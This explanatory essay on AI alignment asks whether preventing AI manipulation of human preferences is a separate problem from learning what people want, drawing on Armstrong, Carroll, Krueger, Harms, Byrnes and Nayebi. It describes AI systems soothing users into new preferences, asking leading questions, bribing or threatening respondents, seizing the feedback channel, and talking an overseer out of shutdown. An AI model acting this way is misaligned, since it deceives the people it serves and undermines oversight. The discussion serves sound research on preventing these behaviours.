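# Is AI manipulation of human preferences a separate problem from working out what humans want?

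## The two problems and the ways they could be separate

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people want. Developers of any system that talks to people, recommends things to them or learns from their reactions face two alignment problems. They have to work out what those people want, well enough for a machine to act on it, and they have to keep the machine from changing those wants in ways it should not. Alignment researchers disagree about whether these are separate problems, and the answer affects which work should come first.

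Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a case in which the two problems overlap. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any later requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order her fast food, and the assistant cannot follow both instructions.

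In the second half of the example, the assistant helps cause the change. Its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health raises that satisfaction more than steadily encouraging her to eat well does, so it soothes her. Alice goes back to routinely eating badly, stops worrying and is content. Carroll and colleagues stipulate that her satisfaction is real. She now endorses what the assistant did, though at the beginning she might have found this outcome horrifying and called the assistant manipulative.

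### The terms

Alice's craving for a burger on a Tuesday evening is a preference, meaning something she wants or would choose at a given time, however briefly. Her belief that she ought to look after her body is a value, a more lasting standard by which she judges outcomes and her own cravings. When she tells the assistant to refuse her future requests, she expresses a meta-preference, which is a preference about her own preferences or how they may change. Many authors use "preference" and "value" interchangeably, which is harmless unless a person's preferences conflict with their values, as Alice's do.

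A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each outcome or step, and engineers use it to represent what a system should pursue. Alice's changing preferences make it hard to choose one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that at the start she would rate a year of healthy eating 8 out of 10 and a year of carefree fast food 1. If the assistant keeps encouraging her, she eats well but misses the fast food, and afterwards rates the year 6. If it soothes her, she has the carefree year of fast food and afterwards rates it 9. A system that maximises her final rating will soothe her, since 9 is higher than 6, while one that maximises her initial rating will encourage her, since 8 is higher than 1. All four ratings are Alice's honest judgements, and they don't settle whether the system should use the initial pair or the final pair. Carroll and colleagues build a formal model around that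 choice.

In value learning, the system infers Alice's reward function from what she does, what she answers and how she rates the results. Hardly anyone proposes writing the function by hand. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala describes these systems as learning human values and then trying to act on them. He says there is no satisfactory definition of human values, and argues that the standard concept of preference does not provide one.

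Influence is any effect of an AI on a person's beliefs, preferences or values, good or bad. Alice's tastes would have shifted somewhat over a year anyway, so Carroll and colleagues compare how her evaluations develop with how they would have developed had the system done nothing, and they count any difference as influence. By that measure, a therapy chatbot that relieves a patient's fears and a program that teaches a child to like algebra both influence people. A system has an influence incentive when it scores best on its objective by changing the person. Alice's assistant has one because it can get the 9 only by changing how she feels about her health.

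Manipulation is objectionable influence, and part of the dispute is what makes it objectionable. The outward form of an interaction is not enough to determine whether it is manipulative. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) compares a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees, which almost everybody finds harmless, with brainwashing that leaves people obedient and ready to betray their old ideals, which most people condemn. He then asks what to say if the conversation and the brainwashing turn out to be the same thing. At present no human being can overwhelm most others in so short a talk, so people have had little practice applying their ordinary moral intuitions to such a case.

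Some changes of preference deserve respect, and these are usually called legitimate changes. Alice might go back to eating burgers because a doctor tells her that the alarming test result belonged to another patient. An assistant that still refused to order them would be enforcing a wish she no longer has reason to hold.

### What each problem asks

Determining Alice's values means saying what she wants, or would want on reflection, precisely enough for the assistant to act on it. Preventing manipulation means ensuring that the assistant does not change her beliefs, preferences or values in objectionable ways, while leaving it free to inform her, advise her and argue with her. It needs that freedom because an assistant that never spoke would manipulate no one but would be useless to Alice.

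Either problem can occur with little sign of the other. Suppose the assistant never mentioned food, and Alice changed her mind because winter came and she was tired. The assistant hasn't manipulated her, but it still has to decide whether her September instruction outranks her January one. Or suppose Alice has always wanted to eat well, but her assistant, whose owner takes a commission from a burger chain, falsely tells her that every other kitchen in town has closed, so she orders the burger. Nearly everyone would object to the lie, even though it's clear what Alice wants.

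The soothing assistant falls between these cases. Judging whether it manipulated Alice seems to require a view on whether calm or health matters more to her. But forming that view seems to require knowing whether the soothed Alice's opinion counts, which depends on whether the assistant manipulated her.

### Three senses of "separate"

People who ask whether the two problems are separate may mean any of three things. The labels below are for convenience and are not established terms.

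- Two problems are separate by definition if someone can state one of them without assuming an answer to the other.
- They are separate by solution if solving one would leave the other unsolved.
- They are separate in research order if people can do useful work on one before anyone has solved the other.

Each of the three relations can hold in one direction without holding in the other. For example, the definition of manipulation might depend on human values without the definition of human values depending on manipulation, or the reverse.

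Measuring blood pressure poses a similar pair of problems without any AI. A doctor wants to know a patient's usual blood pressure, but many people's pressure rises when a doctor measures it. So the doctor has to find the usual pressure and also keep the visit from raising it. These tasks are not separate by definition, because whether a reading of 140 is raised depends on the patient's usual pressure. They are separate by solution, because a perfectly calm patient with a faulty cuff still gets a wrong reading, and a doctor who already knew the patient's usual pressure would still see it rise at the next visit. They are also separate in research order. A clinic that knows only that nerves tend to raise blood pressure can let patients sit quietly for five minutes, or send them home with a cuff, before it knows any patient's usual pressure.

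Two problems can also be separate by definition but not in research order, as in an analogy from Armstrong's *Assuming we've solved X, could we do Y*. He imagines researchers in 1933, just after the physicist Leó Szilárd had hypothesised the nuclear chain reaction, who ask whether they could build a bomb "assuming we've solved" chain reactions. Anyone can say what a bomb of enormous power would be without knowing nuclear physics, but nobody could design a nuclear bomb before working out chain reactions in some detail.

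Armstrong pointed out that whether the bomb is separate by solution depends on what "solved" means. The researchers have nothing left to solve if they have detailed plans for a bomb, with all the calculations, that a rich industrial state could carry out. But they still have almost all of the work to do if they know only that some collection of matter supports a chain reaction.

The idea of "solving" human values is similarly vague. A complete account of what Alice wants would include her considered opinion of every way an assistant might talk to her, so developers could use it to identify the conversations she would object to. An account of her tastes in food wouldn't help them do this. Even with the complete account, a system could predict Alice's objections perfectly and still manipulate her if its training rewarded something other than respecting them.

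### Four positions

Four views of the relation recur in the dispute.

- Manipulation is a distinct problem, which researchers can define and prevent without first working out what people want.
- Manipulation is a minor part of determining human values, one of many things that a good account of those values would get right along the way.
- Determining human values subsumes the problem of manipulation, because nobody can say which influence is objectionable without drawing on those values.
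- The dependence runs the other way, because the question of what people want has no settled answer until someone has excluded improper influence on them.

People who hold these views do not all mean the same thing by "separate". Someone who thinks manipulation can't be defined without reference to human values can still consistently urge engineers to start work on manipulation tomorrow, as the clinic does with its quiet room. Someone who calls manipulation a minor part of the problem is talking mostly about solutions, and expects that getting the values right would leave little else to solve. One could also hold that each problem can be defined only in terms of the other, in which case researchers would have to alternate between the two, improving their understanding of each in turn.

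### Where the dispute arose

The dispute grew out of work on value learning in the 2010s. Writing values directly into a machine is very hard, and mistakes could have grave consequences. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, recounts that Daniel Dewey in 2011 and others after him therefore suggested that a system learn its values during development, much as children do. Programmers could give it feedback and corrections as it learned.

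Armstrong was worried by one difference between learning values and learning facts, which is that a system learning values already has some and may act on them while it learns the rest. If it can predict whether its programmer will answer yes or no to "Should I do action A?", it can choose whether and how to ask. It might ask when the programmer is tired, use ambiguous language, or ask a leading question. It might also exploit the trolley problem, a pair of thought experiments in which people react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of the train. The two situations are formally similar, so a system that has to generalise from simple examples can steer its conclusions by choosing which one to ask about. In extreme cases, it might bribe or threaten the respondent, or take over the communication channel and feed itself the answers.

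Of these tactics, taking over the channel corrupts only the evidence about the programmer's values and leaves the values unchanged, whereas skilful leading questions may change what the programmer thinks. Either tactic leaves the system with the wrong values, but only leading questions can do to the programmer what the assistant did to Alice.

In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong describes a more general difficulty. If people's future values depend on contingent facts, a sufficiently powerful agent can manipulate the values by manipulating the facts. But if contingent facts aren't allowed to shape the values, they remain underdetermined, and an agent tasked with maximising them would lack a well-defined goal.

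The question of whether the two problems are separate came up at an AI safety unconference, an informal meeting whose participants set the programme. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, wanted to discuss debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. To get to that topic, he proposed assuming that human values had already been defined and asking whether a debating AI could implement the definition safely. The group had in mind a definition based roughly on what people would answer if they could ponder a question for thousands of years. Armstrong objected that an AI could coerce or trick people while they pondered, just as it could during the debate. The people implementing the definition still face the whole problem of trickery unless the definition spells out what trickery is, in which case much of that problem is already solved.

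His remedy was to state the assumption exactly. A group could assume it has an algorithm that, after running for a decade, would compute what humans would decide after a thousand years of debate. It could then ask whether anyone can approximate the output in reasonable time and, separately, whether what humans would decide is a good definition of human values. Or it could assume only a few properties that the right definition very likely has, such as that the extinction of all intelligent beings is undesirable, and check whether debate would lead there. Both approaches let people work on implementation before anyone has finished the definition.

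Krueger explained in the comments that he wanted to separate an idealised process that defines "what we want" from a means of approximating that definition. He imagined two copies of himself, one making a decision with AI advisers and the other making it alone. If they disagreed, he would be more inclined to trust the one who decided alone, because he worried that the advisers might have an undesirable influence. The separation is harder than it sounds, since even in this example he trusts the unaided copy only because he already regards some influence as undesirable. The reply was that separating the two is useful but that nobody can do it fully yet. Krueger answered that it seemed reasonable to assume that there is, in principle, a tolerable way to specify "manipulation", and he asked whether Armstrong disagreed.

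Armstrong answered at length in 2019, by which time he had come to doubt that any such specification would disentangle the two. Researchers have not settled the question since, and Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, published a new attempt to answer it in May 2026.

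## Telling manipulation from explanation

Armstrong's doubt was about the boundary between manipulation and explanation. An assistant changes what Alice thinks whether it explains something to her or manipulates her, so developers who want to forbid manipulation but allow explanation have to say how the two differ. Forbidding "wrongful influence" isn't enough, because they would still need to know which influence is wrongful. Philosophers mostly avoid that kind of definition too. Allen Wood, for example, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), prefers to define the word by objective facts about a situation, which can then serve as reasons for condemning it. If some such fact identified manipulation without reference to what people want, manipulation would be separate by definition from determining human values.

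Two cases help to test the candidates. Suppose Alice's doctor offers her an operation or a course of tablets, and her AI assistant favours the operation. In the first case, the assistant tells Alice it is making an emotional appeal, then asks her to picture her daughter's wedding in ten years with an empty chair in the front row. It gives her no new facts. In the second, it writes her a briefing in which every sentence is true. The briefing opens with a patient who recovered well from the operation, gives the survival rate for the operation but the death rate for the tablets, and mentions the months of rehabilitation at the end of a long paragraph.

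Many people would accept the appeal but object to the briefing. The appeal resembles graphic smoking warnings, which do not seem obviously manipulative even when smokers learn nothing new from them.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Some accounts hold that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. The clearest examples would be hypnosis and subliminal advertising, if they worked as well as people imagine, because they would produce behaviour without any deliberation. Neither of Alice's assistants does this, since she thinks about both the empty chair and the figures. A definition this strict excludes what both assistants do, along with guilt trips, nagging and most of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

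Loosening the definition to cover any non-rational influence makes it too broad. The appeal now counts as manipulation because it works on Alice's feelings without giving her evidence, but so does asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own behaviour, or dressing well for an interview. Defenders can reply that fitting emotions are part of good reasoning, but they then have to say which emotions are fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is close to the original question of which influences are manipulative.

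Some philosophers, including Jason Hanna and Massimo Renzo, hold instead that manipulation interferes with a person's reasoning or with their response to reasons. This view handles the briefing better, since a reader who gets a survival rate for one treatment and a death rate for the other will struggle to compare them. It leaves open whether the reasons that matter are those Alice accepts now, those she would accept on reflection, or those that concern her health, whatever she thinks of it.

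A second family of accounts holds that concealment makes influence manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert when the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. On this view, the appeal is not manipulative, because Alice knows what the assistant is doing and can argue with it, but the briefing is manipulative if she takes it for an even-handed summary.

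Elsewhere the three authors describe a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Some friends parade martinis in front of the person, who sees what they are doing and gives in. Other friends secretly agree to post true articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person will see them, and the person decides to stay sober. The authors say that only the friends who posted the articles manipulated anyone, even though the articles were true and led to a decision the person agrees is better.

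Open guilt trips and nagging are hard for this account to explain, because people call them manipulative even though the target can hardly miss them. The paper answers that a target who can't resist was coerced, and one who could have resisted merely acted on bad reasons.

Explanation is a harder case for them. No reader sees everything a writer left out, so part of any explanation's influence is hidden. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks how much an influencer would have to disclose. Must a government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packets also explain the psychology that makes them work? Their answer is no, because people have a fair idea of why the warnings are there, and an influence counts as hidden only when it defeats reliable assumptions like these. Whether the briefing is covert therefore depends on what Alice can reasonably assume about a briefing. She presumably assumes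 that the assistant chose the facts that matter to her decision, and nobody can check that without some idea of what matters to her.

They also require that someone intend the concealment, which fits AI systems poorly. Alice's soothing assistant picked up its behaviour in training, possibly without anyone intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, an algorithm that tries out notifications and layouts and keeps whichever raise engagement. It may end up influencing users in ways that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. The philosopher Michael Klenk suggests looking at function instead of intention. *Rethinking Manipulation*, his post on a Cardiff University blog, gives the example of a subscription that is hard to cancel. The design's function is to lock users in, so the effect is no accident. Under Klenk's own definition, manipulation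 depends on whether the influencer disregards whether its method shows people reasons for doing what it wants. The soothing assistant would meet that definition, since its training rewarded Alice's contentment however the assistant produced it.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls a third account, trickery, the most influential. Robert Noggle set out a version in 1996, arguing that beliefs, desires and emotions have their own standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is relevant to the choice at hand. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards. On this account, a wholly true briefing can manipulate Alice by drawing her attention to the patient who recovered and away from the rehabilitation. The appeal is harder to judge, and its frankness doesn't settle whether it is manipulative. Alice's fear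 suits the facts if the operation would greatly improve her chance of being at the wedding, but the assistant has frightened her out of all proportion if it would add only a few days to her life.

Anyone applying this account has to decide which facts are relevant and how much fear is appropriate, and both depend partly on Alice. Six months of rehabilitation may matter little to someone who works at a desk and wants to live as long as possible, but it may be decisive for a dancer.

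Philosophers disagree about whose standard to apply. Noggle (1996) uses the manipulator's own standard, under which people manipulate when they try to induce a state of mind they themselves think faulty. Developers could then define manipulation as a mismatch between what an AI treats as relevant and what it presents to the person, without having to settle Alice's values. But under this definition, an AI that sincerely overrated survival and slanted every briefing to match would not count as manipulative. It would under Hanna's objective standard, but someone would then have to determine what is in fact relevant to Alice.

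Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out nagging and emotional blackmail, which work by pressure. In 2025 Noggle proposed that trickery and pressure both induce mistakes, and that people who give in to pressure make the mistake of acting against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen questions whether pressure works that way. In a book of the same year, he argued that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. He treats it as a cluster of features, such as concealment, exploited weaknesses and unwanted effects. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, to a greater or lesser degree, so there is no clear point at which manipulation begins.

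### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong reached a similar conclusion in 2019 by considering an AI's incentives. An AI that needs people to act a certain way to achieve its goal has a reason to influence them. A friendly AI also has a reason to care about their mental states, since it would at least want them to be happy. Only an AI indifferent to what people do and feel would have no such reason. Developers therefore can't identify manipulative systems by looking for an interest in people's minds. Armstrong calls this interest an urge to manipulate, but here he shows only that almost any capable AI has a reason to influence people, as doctors and teachers do.

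He next argues that a clever manipulator uses all the methods he himself would use if he were fully aligned with his listener, knew more than they did, and wanted to tell them something important. He would simplify, leave out irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones, emphasise whatever helped them grasp his position, and play down whatever would only confuse them.

Requiring truthfulness doesn't separate manipulation from explanation. People can manipulate others by telling them only true things. They can even do it without leaving anything out, by choosing the order of the facts. Alice's briefing could include every published figure on both treatments and still leave her with the impression the assistant aimed to give.

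Armstrong thinks the only remaining difference between explanation and manipulation is in the result, namely whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better. He considers this very subtle to measure. If developers did measure it and rewarded the AI for it, they would be rewarding it for producing a particular set of mental states, which he describes as rewarding it for manipulating people. He also notes that manipulation is usually defined by the means someone uses, not the end result.

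A commenter on the argument asked whether a teacher who aims at a student's understanding is therefore manipulating the student. The teacher is not, in the ordinary sense of the word, so the last step of the argument can't show that aiming at understanding is manipulation. That step does support the narrower point that rewarding an AI for the final state of someone's mind doesn't limit how the AI produces that state. An assistant scored on Alice's answers to twenty questions about her operation could drill her on those twenty questions, or frighten her into studying.

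Developers might try to prevent manipulation by making the AI indifferent to what people end up thinking. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes sees a lot in favour of this idea, since an adviser with no stake in what people conclude isn't steering them towards a particular conclusion. He rejects it because he wants future AI systems to discover important, unintuitive truths and explain them to people. He doubts that a brain-like AI could do that without caring whether its listeners understood, because it would have to notice where they were confused and plan clearer explanations. And because beliefs and desires are entangled, an AI that influences people's beliefs also influences their desires.

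The commenter also doubted that understanding is so hard to measure, since teachers seem to do it. Armstrong replied that some religious groups regard secular education as indoctrination. He said greater understanding tends to come with a more individualist outlook and less respect for traditional practices. He mostly likes those changes, but they are changes in values, and he can see why people with different values would object.

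As the commenter noticed, that reply isn't about measurement. An exam can establish whether a student can solve quadratic equations, and almost everyone will agree on the result. But judging whether a change of outlook that came with the schooling was legitimate requires values, so an exam can't settle it. The teachers are therefore a good counterexample to Armstrong on narrow subjects.

Another commenter thought manipulation through false understanding was easier to deal with, because developers might test a person's understanding by how well they can predict things. This commenter was more worried about manipulation that shifts the balance between parts of a mind that want different things, for instance by directing attention to some of them. Alice wants both comfort and health, and an assistant could strengthen either desire through its choice of topics, without misleading her.

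### How true evidence can lead to a worse choice

Krueger, whose question had prompted the argument, agreed that there were difficulties and added another. He said a person can be manipulated even when their understanding really improves. In his example, a person chooses between two options with uncertain returns, like two slot machines. The person expects A to return 1 on average and B to return 2, but the true averages are 1/2 and 2/3. The person is too optimistic about both but ranks them correctly, and so chooses B.

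Someone now shows this person a large amount of true evidence about B and none about A.

| What the person has seen | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Choice | True average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 2 | B | 2/3 |
| Evidence about B only | 1 | 2/3 | A | 1/2 |
| Evidence about both | 1/2 | 2/3 | B | 2/3 |

The evidence removes an error of 4/3 in the person's estimate for B and leaves their estimate for A unchanged, so their beliefs are now more accurate. But they now choose A, and lose 1/6 on every choice. Krueger argued that this should count as manipulation if the informant did it on purpose.

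A little evidence is enough to cause the switch. Krueger gives each of the person's initial estimates a variance of 1. Suppose individual returns also have a variance of 1. After *n* observations of B that average 2/3, a person who updates by Bayes' rule will estimate B at (2 + 2*n*/3)/(1 + *n*). After three observations, this estimate is 1, level with A. After four, it is 14/15, so the person switches to A.

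If the choice repeats, the harm may not last. A person who has started choosing A sees what it returns. By the same arithmetic, three returns averaging 1/2 would lower their estimate for A to 5/8. That is below 2/3, so they would go back to B, having lost about half a unit in all. Alice can't correct her choice this way, because she will choose between the operation and the tablets only once.

One obvious fix is to check whether people's choices improve, not just their beliefs. This works in Krueger's example because the returns are numbers and the person wants higher ones. In Alice's case, someone would have to judge how many months of rehabilitation a given gain in survival is worth to her, which depends on her values. The fix also conflicts with the covert account, under which the friends manipulated the martini drinker by secretly posting true articles, even though they led to a better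 decision.

The commenter who had brought up teachers proposed giving the AI a rule for choosing what to tell people, instead of a target for what they should end up thinking. The AI would use a person's current beliefs and preferences to estimate how much each piece of information is worth to them, and choose what to tell them based on that estimate. Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information, which is how much a person expects their choice to improve if they learn something before choosing.

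Krueger saw several flaws in using value of information to define manipulation. He borrowed an example from Mati Roy, in which someone tells another person something true and informative that only makes them sadder. The information doesn't help with any decision, yet sharing it doesn't really seem like manipulation. He was also uneasy about requiring information to have maximal or sufficient value, because manipulation seemed to him a difference in kind, not degree. And value of information is calculated from the recipient's own beliefs, so it can never be negative, even when the AI knows that the recipient is mistaken and will make a worse choice after hearing the information.

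This last flaw shows up in the two-option example. On Krueger's figures, the person would expect to gain about 0.08 per choice from learning B's true average, because B has roughly a one in six chance of turning out worse than 1, in which case they could switch to A. They actually lose about 0.17. They would expect the same 0.08 gain from learning A's true average, which would do no harm because they would keep choosing B. An AI that could give only one report would have no reason, on this criterion, to prefer the harmless one. If it could give both, it would, since together they are worth about 0.20 to the person, who would then choose correctly.

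Krueger mentioned that one could instead measure the actual change in the recipient's prospects, though he didn't like that as a definition. Both measures depend on the recipient's preferences. The commenter readily accepted this and pointed out that knowing whether a cake contains chocolate is more useful to someone who likes chocolate.

### Whether a workable definition could still exist

Krueger objected mainly to the form of Armstrong's argument. Krueger had claimed only that a specification of manipulation plausibly exists, which is his default view of all human concepts. He thought Armstrong had shown that naive attempts to specify it fail, and that it is much harder to show that no attempt could succeed. He allowed that there might be no specification, or one too complex for people to grasp, or several conflicting notions that people call by the same word.

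The philosophical literature fits the last of these possibilities fairly well. In one of the earliest analyses, Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that people manipulate others either by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. Philosophers still disagree about what these two methods have in common. Their disagreement is some evidence against a single definition, but not against several narrower ones. Anne Barnhill, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that for many practical purposes it is better to identify the particular feature of an influence that bothers us and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem.

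Developers might also specify what an AI may do instead of defining manipulation. The commenter compared this with computer security, where allowing only what is on an approved list is typically safer than blocking only what is on a forbidden list. For an AI, the approved list would describe what it means to explain something. Armstrong agreed that explanation can be defined, but he wasn't confident that anyone could define it in a way that excludes manipulation.

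Such a list might allow Alice's assistant to describe treatments only by giving the same kinds of evidence for each, in the same format. The assistant would then have to report survival rates and recovery times for both the operation and the tablets. The same rule would prevent the loss in Krueger's example by requiring evidence about A as well as B. But it would also rule out the frank emotional appeal, which many people would accept from a friend. Someone would still have to choose which treatments and outcomes the assistant must report, and a rule that left out rehabilitation would permit much of the original slant.

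### How much the boundary depends on values

The commenter who worried about divided minds thought the problem couldn't be solved in full generality. They suggested starting with an imprecise model of what a person approves of, and using it to restrict which explanations the AI may give and which questions it may ask. Armstrong agreed. He wrote that notions such as manipulation depend partly on values, but that people don't need all human values to define them.

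Byrnes suspects a closer connection. He thinks people tend to call an interaction "counsel" when it seems good to them and "manipulation" when it seems bad, and that this overall impression matters in addition to the interaction's particular features. If only the impression mattered, an AI would have to predict a person's impression of an interaction before it could tell whether it was manipulating them.

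The cases suggest that how much an AI must know about a person's values to recognize manipulation varies a good deal. It needs to know only that the person prefers higher returns to see that one-sided evidence about option B harms them. It needs only a rough idea of how Alice weighs survival against a long recovery to see the slant in her briefing. The case of the soothing assistant requires much more knowledge, because the assistant changed how Alice weighs calm against health. Armstrong's claim is most convincing where the AI affects a person's beliefs about how to get what they already want, and weakest where it changes what they want.

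If Armstrong is right, defining manipulation requires determining some human values, though not all of them, so the two problems are not separate by definition. His argument leaves open whether people must also define manipulation before they can say what anyone wants.

The two problems remain separate because solving one would not solve the other. Developers could know enough about Alice to recognise a slanted briefing and still not know most of what she wants. Armstrong argues that almost any goal gives an assistant a reason to influence her, and knowing everything she wants would not remove that reason.

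Some work on manipulation can also come before working out what humans want. Armstrong accepts that extreme manipulation differs from explanation even if no line divides the two, and he expects that banning certain practices could help, especially while AI systems have limited abilities. Developers can forbid an assistant to lie about which restaurants are open, or require it to describe two treatments in the same terms, before they have a detailed model of the user. They would need such a model to judge subtler cases, such as whether to mention a six-month recovery in the first or last paragraph of Alice's briefing.

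## Attempts to define manipulation without a theory of human values

Alignment researchers have proposed their own definitions of manipulation, hoping that a machine could use them to avoid manipulating people before anyone had settled what people want. Most of these definitions compare what a person wants after an AI has acted with some alternative, such as what the person would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. The difficulty is choosing the alternative without already having a view about what the person ought to want.

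Byrnes reviews many of the candidate definitions in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He was looking for what the researcher John Wentworth calls a "True Name", which for Byrnes's purposes means a definition precise enough to hold up when a very capable AI looks for loopholes in it or comes to understand the world in new terms. A notion of manipulation that works well enough between friends may not hold up under those conditions.

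### What the person would want if the AI did nothing

Max Harms works on corrigibility, which is an AI's disposition to let its overseers correct it and shut it down. He needs a measure of manipulation because an AI can avoid shutdown by disabling the off switch or by talking its overseer out of pressing it. In 2024 he proposed comparing two forecasts of the overseer's values, one if the AI carries out its plan and one if it does nothing. The more the forecasts differ, the worse the plan scores.

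Each forecast is a probability distribution over the values the person might have. Harms suggests, as one option, scoring their similarity as exp(−*D*), where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Identical forecasts score 1, and the score approaches 0 as they diverge.

Suppose Alice, left alone, would have an 80% chance of still putting her health first at the end of the year and a 20% chance of putting comfort first. If the soothing assistant reverses these figures, *D* is 0.6 × ln 4, or about 0.83, and the similarity is 0.44. An assistant that lowered her chance of putting health first only to 70% would give a similarity of 0.97.

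This rule penalises the soothing assistant without anyone having to decide whether health or comfort is better for Alice. But a year of conversations about philosophy that moved her equally far would also score 0.44. Harms acknowledged that his measure discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would endorse, even by discussing the history of philosophy, and that he knew of no better formalism. In the terms used earlier, his measure penalises all influence.

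Byrnes thought the rule was worse than Harms admitted, because even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied that he meant to protect only what a person wants for its own sake. The AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it may not change how much they care about pigs by telling them harrowing stories about pigs' suffering. Byrnes then added to his post that he might have overstated the problem.

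Harms's distinction is clear in the shop example but harder to apply in the pig example. Someone who gives up pork after learning how farms keep pigs may have acquired a new value, or may always have cared about animals and only now found out what that implies. To tell which, the AI needs a fairly detailed model of the person's values, though it doesn't need to judge whether those values are good.

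A world in which the AI does nothing is also a poor standard if other people are trying to change Alice. If a burger chain's advertising would have won her over, Harms's rule would penalise an assistant that shielded her from it. He concedes that in the extreme the AI might manipulate her to reproduce the change the advertising would have caused. He suggested asking only what the person would value if the AI froze for the next minute or so. An AI judged that way could help Alice build defences when she asked for them.

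A reader of Harms's proposal suggested that each request should permit an ordinary amount of influence. "Teach me about philosophy" would allow about as much change in the user as philosophy lessons usually bring. Harms found this promising but imagined a propagandist who rewards AI systems for instilling a doctrine in their users. An AI could use all its permitted influence to promote the doctrine. To prevent this, its designers would have to specify which changes philosophy lessons may cause, as well as how large they may be, and it's hard to see how they could do that without a view about which changes are good.

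### What the person would conclude after ideal reflection

Byrnes considers a different standard, based on what the person would conclude alone with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. By this standard, an AI manipulates someone if it pushes them away from those conclusions and advises them if it pushes them towards those conclusions. This would allow philosophy lessons that help the person realise sooner something they would have realised anyway. It would also allow protecting Alice from the burger chain, if on reflection she would put her health first.

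However, the rule covers only the direction in which an assistant changes someone's preferences, and not the method it uses. If an assistant hypnotised Alice into loving vegetables, it would count as an adviser because it moved her towards her reflective conclusion, but most people would call this manipulation. Developers could fix the rule by asking what the reflective Alice thinks of hypnosis, but they would then need her considered opinion of every method of persuasion as well as of vegetables.

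Byrnes himself asks whether reflection has a definite result, whether a person given infinite time would go mad, and how many people would end up with true beliefs. He also has no idea what training would give a brain-like AI such an abstract motive. Finally, he wonders whether the rule defines manipulation or sets a different goal for alignment, closer to learning people's values in full. It looks more like a different goal, because anyone who could apply the rule would already have an account of idealised values, which the definition was supposed to avoid needing.

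### Whether the AI aims at what the person ends up wanting

Developers could instead define manipulation by the AI's aims. An AI would be manipulating someone if it optimised for what they end up wanting, choosing its words for the wants they will produce. An adviser that gives the relevant facts and has no stake in the result isn't manipulating anyone, even if the facts change the listener's mind. This definition doesn't require anyone to say which wants are good, so it comes closest of all the candidates to avoiding value judgements.

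Byrnes objects that an AI indifferent to what people end up believing cannot teach them anything difficult. He would prefer an AI that acts like a disagreeable nerd and cares whether its listeners understand.

Two commenters on his post tried to find a way for an AI to teach people without steering them. One proposed that the AI should optimise for people fully understanding its evidence and arguments, but not for the conclusion they reach. If it found powerful arguments that some AI system was misaligned, it would make sure people understood them, but if people then dismissed them out of prejudice, it would not try to get around that prejudice.

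The other commenter would let the AI try to improve a listener's understanding only of the question asked. An AI helping a company write a document on how its models should behave could explain the relevant considerations, but it should ignore what people might later do with their new beliefs. If it feared that the document would turn out badly, it could openly leave a note explaining why, but it should not slant its explanations to change the document. The commenter accepts that this would reduce quality somewhat, but thinks the permitted help would still be very valuable.

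Alice's assistant could follow this rule when she asks how long rehabilitation takes. It could try one explanation after another until she understood, without choosing any wording for its effect on her decision. The rule is less useful if she asks whether she should have the operation. A full answer covers how much the lost months matter to her, and an assistant that helps her think about that is influencing her preferences.

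Good faith is not enough either, as a further comment showed. A committed conspiracy theorist also wants listeners to understand and patiently clears up their confusion. From the inside, this person is no different from Byrnes's nerd. The commenter thought it should also matter whether the listener wants to hear about the subject and how much is at stake if they stay unconvinced, but judging the stakes requires values.

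### Large impact on a person's goals

Another proposal is to train AI systems to avoid large side effects, which researchers already study how to do. Changing someone's goals tends to have large consequences, since the person then acts on the new goals for years. Such an AI might therefore leave people's goals alone, even if nobody has defined manipulation for it.

Byrnes objects that good advice can have as large an impact as manipulation. A doctor who tells a patient that she has a year to live changes nearly everything the patient is trying to do. A penalty on large impacts could also easily miss manipulation with a small impact, such as Alice's slanted briefing, which affects one decision by one person.

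Impact penalties may still be useful as one part of a design. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an AI five separate objectives: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The objectives are strictly ranked, so the AI can't sacrifice a higher-ranked one to do better at its task. For low impact, Nayebi extends attainable utility preservation, which penalises an AI for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. He proves that the resulting system is corrigible in the off-switch game, a mathematical model in which an AI can let a person switch it off or prevent them from doing so.

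Splitting the problem like this avoids defining manipulation as a whole. Rules requiring truthful statements and low impact would forbid the lie about closed restaurants, and perhaps a campaign to change a whole country's diet. If "truthful" means only that each statement is true, the rules would still permit Alice's briefing. Developers could count changes in her priorities as a kind of impact, but they would again face Harms's problem of separating good changes from bad ones.

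### The person's own preferences about being changed

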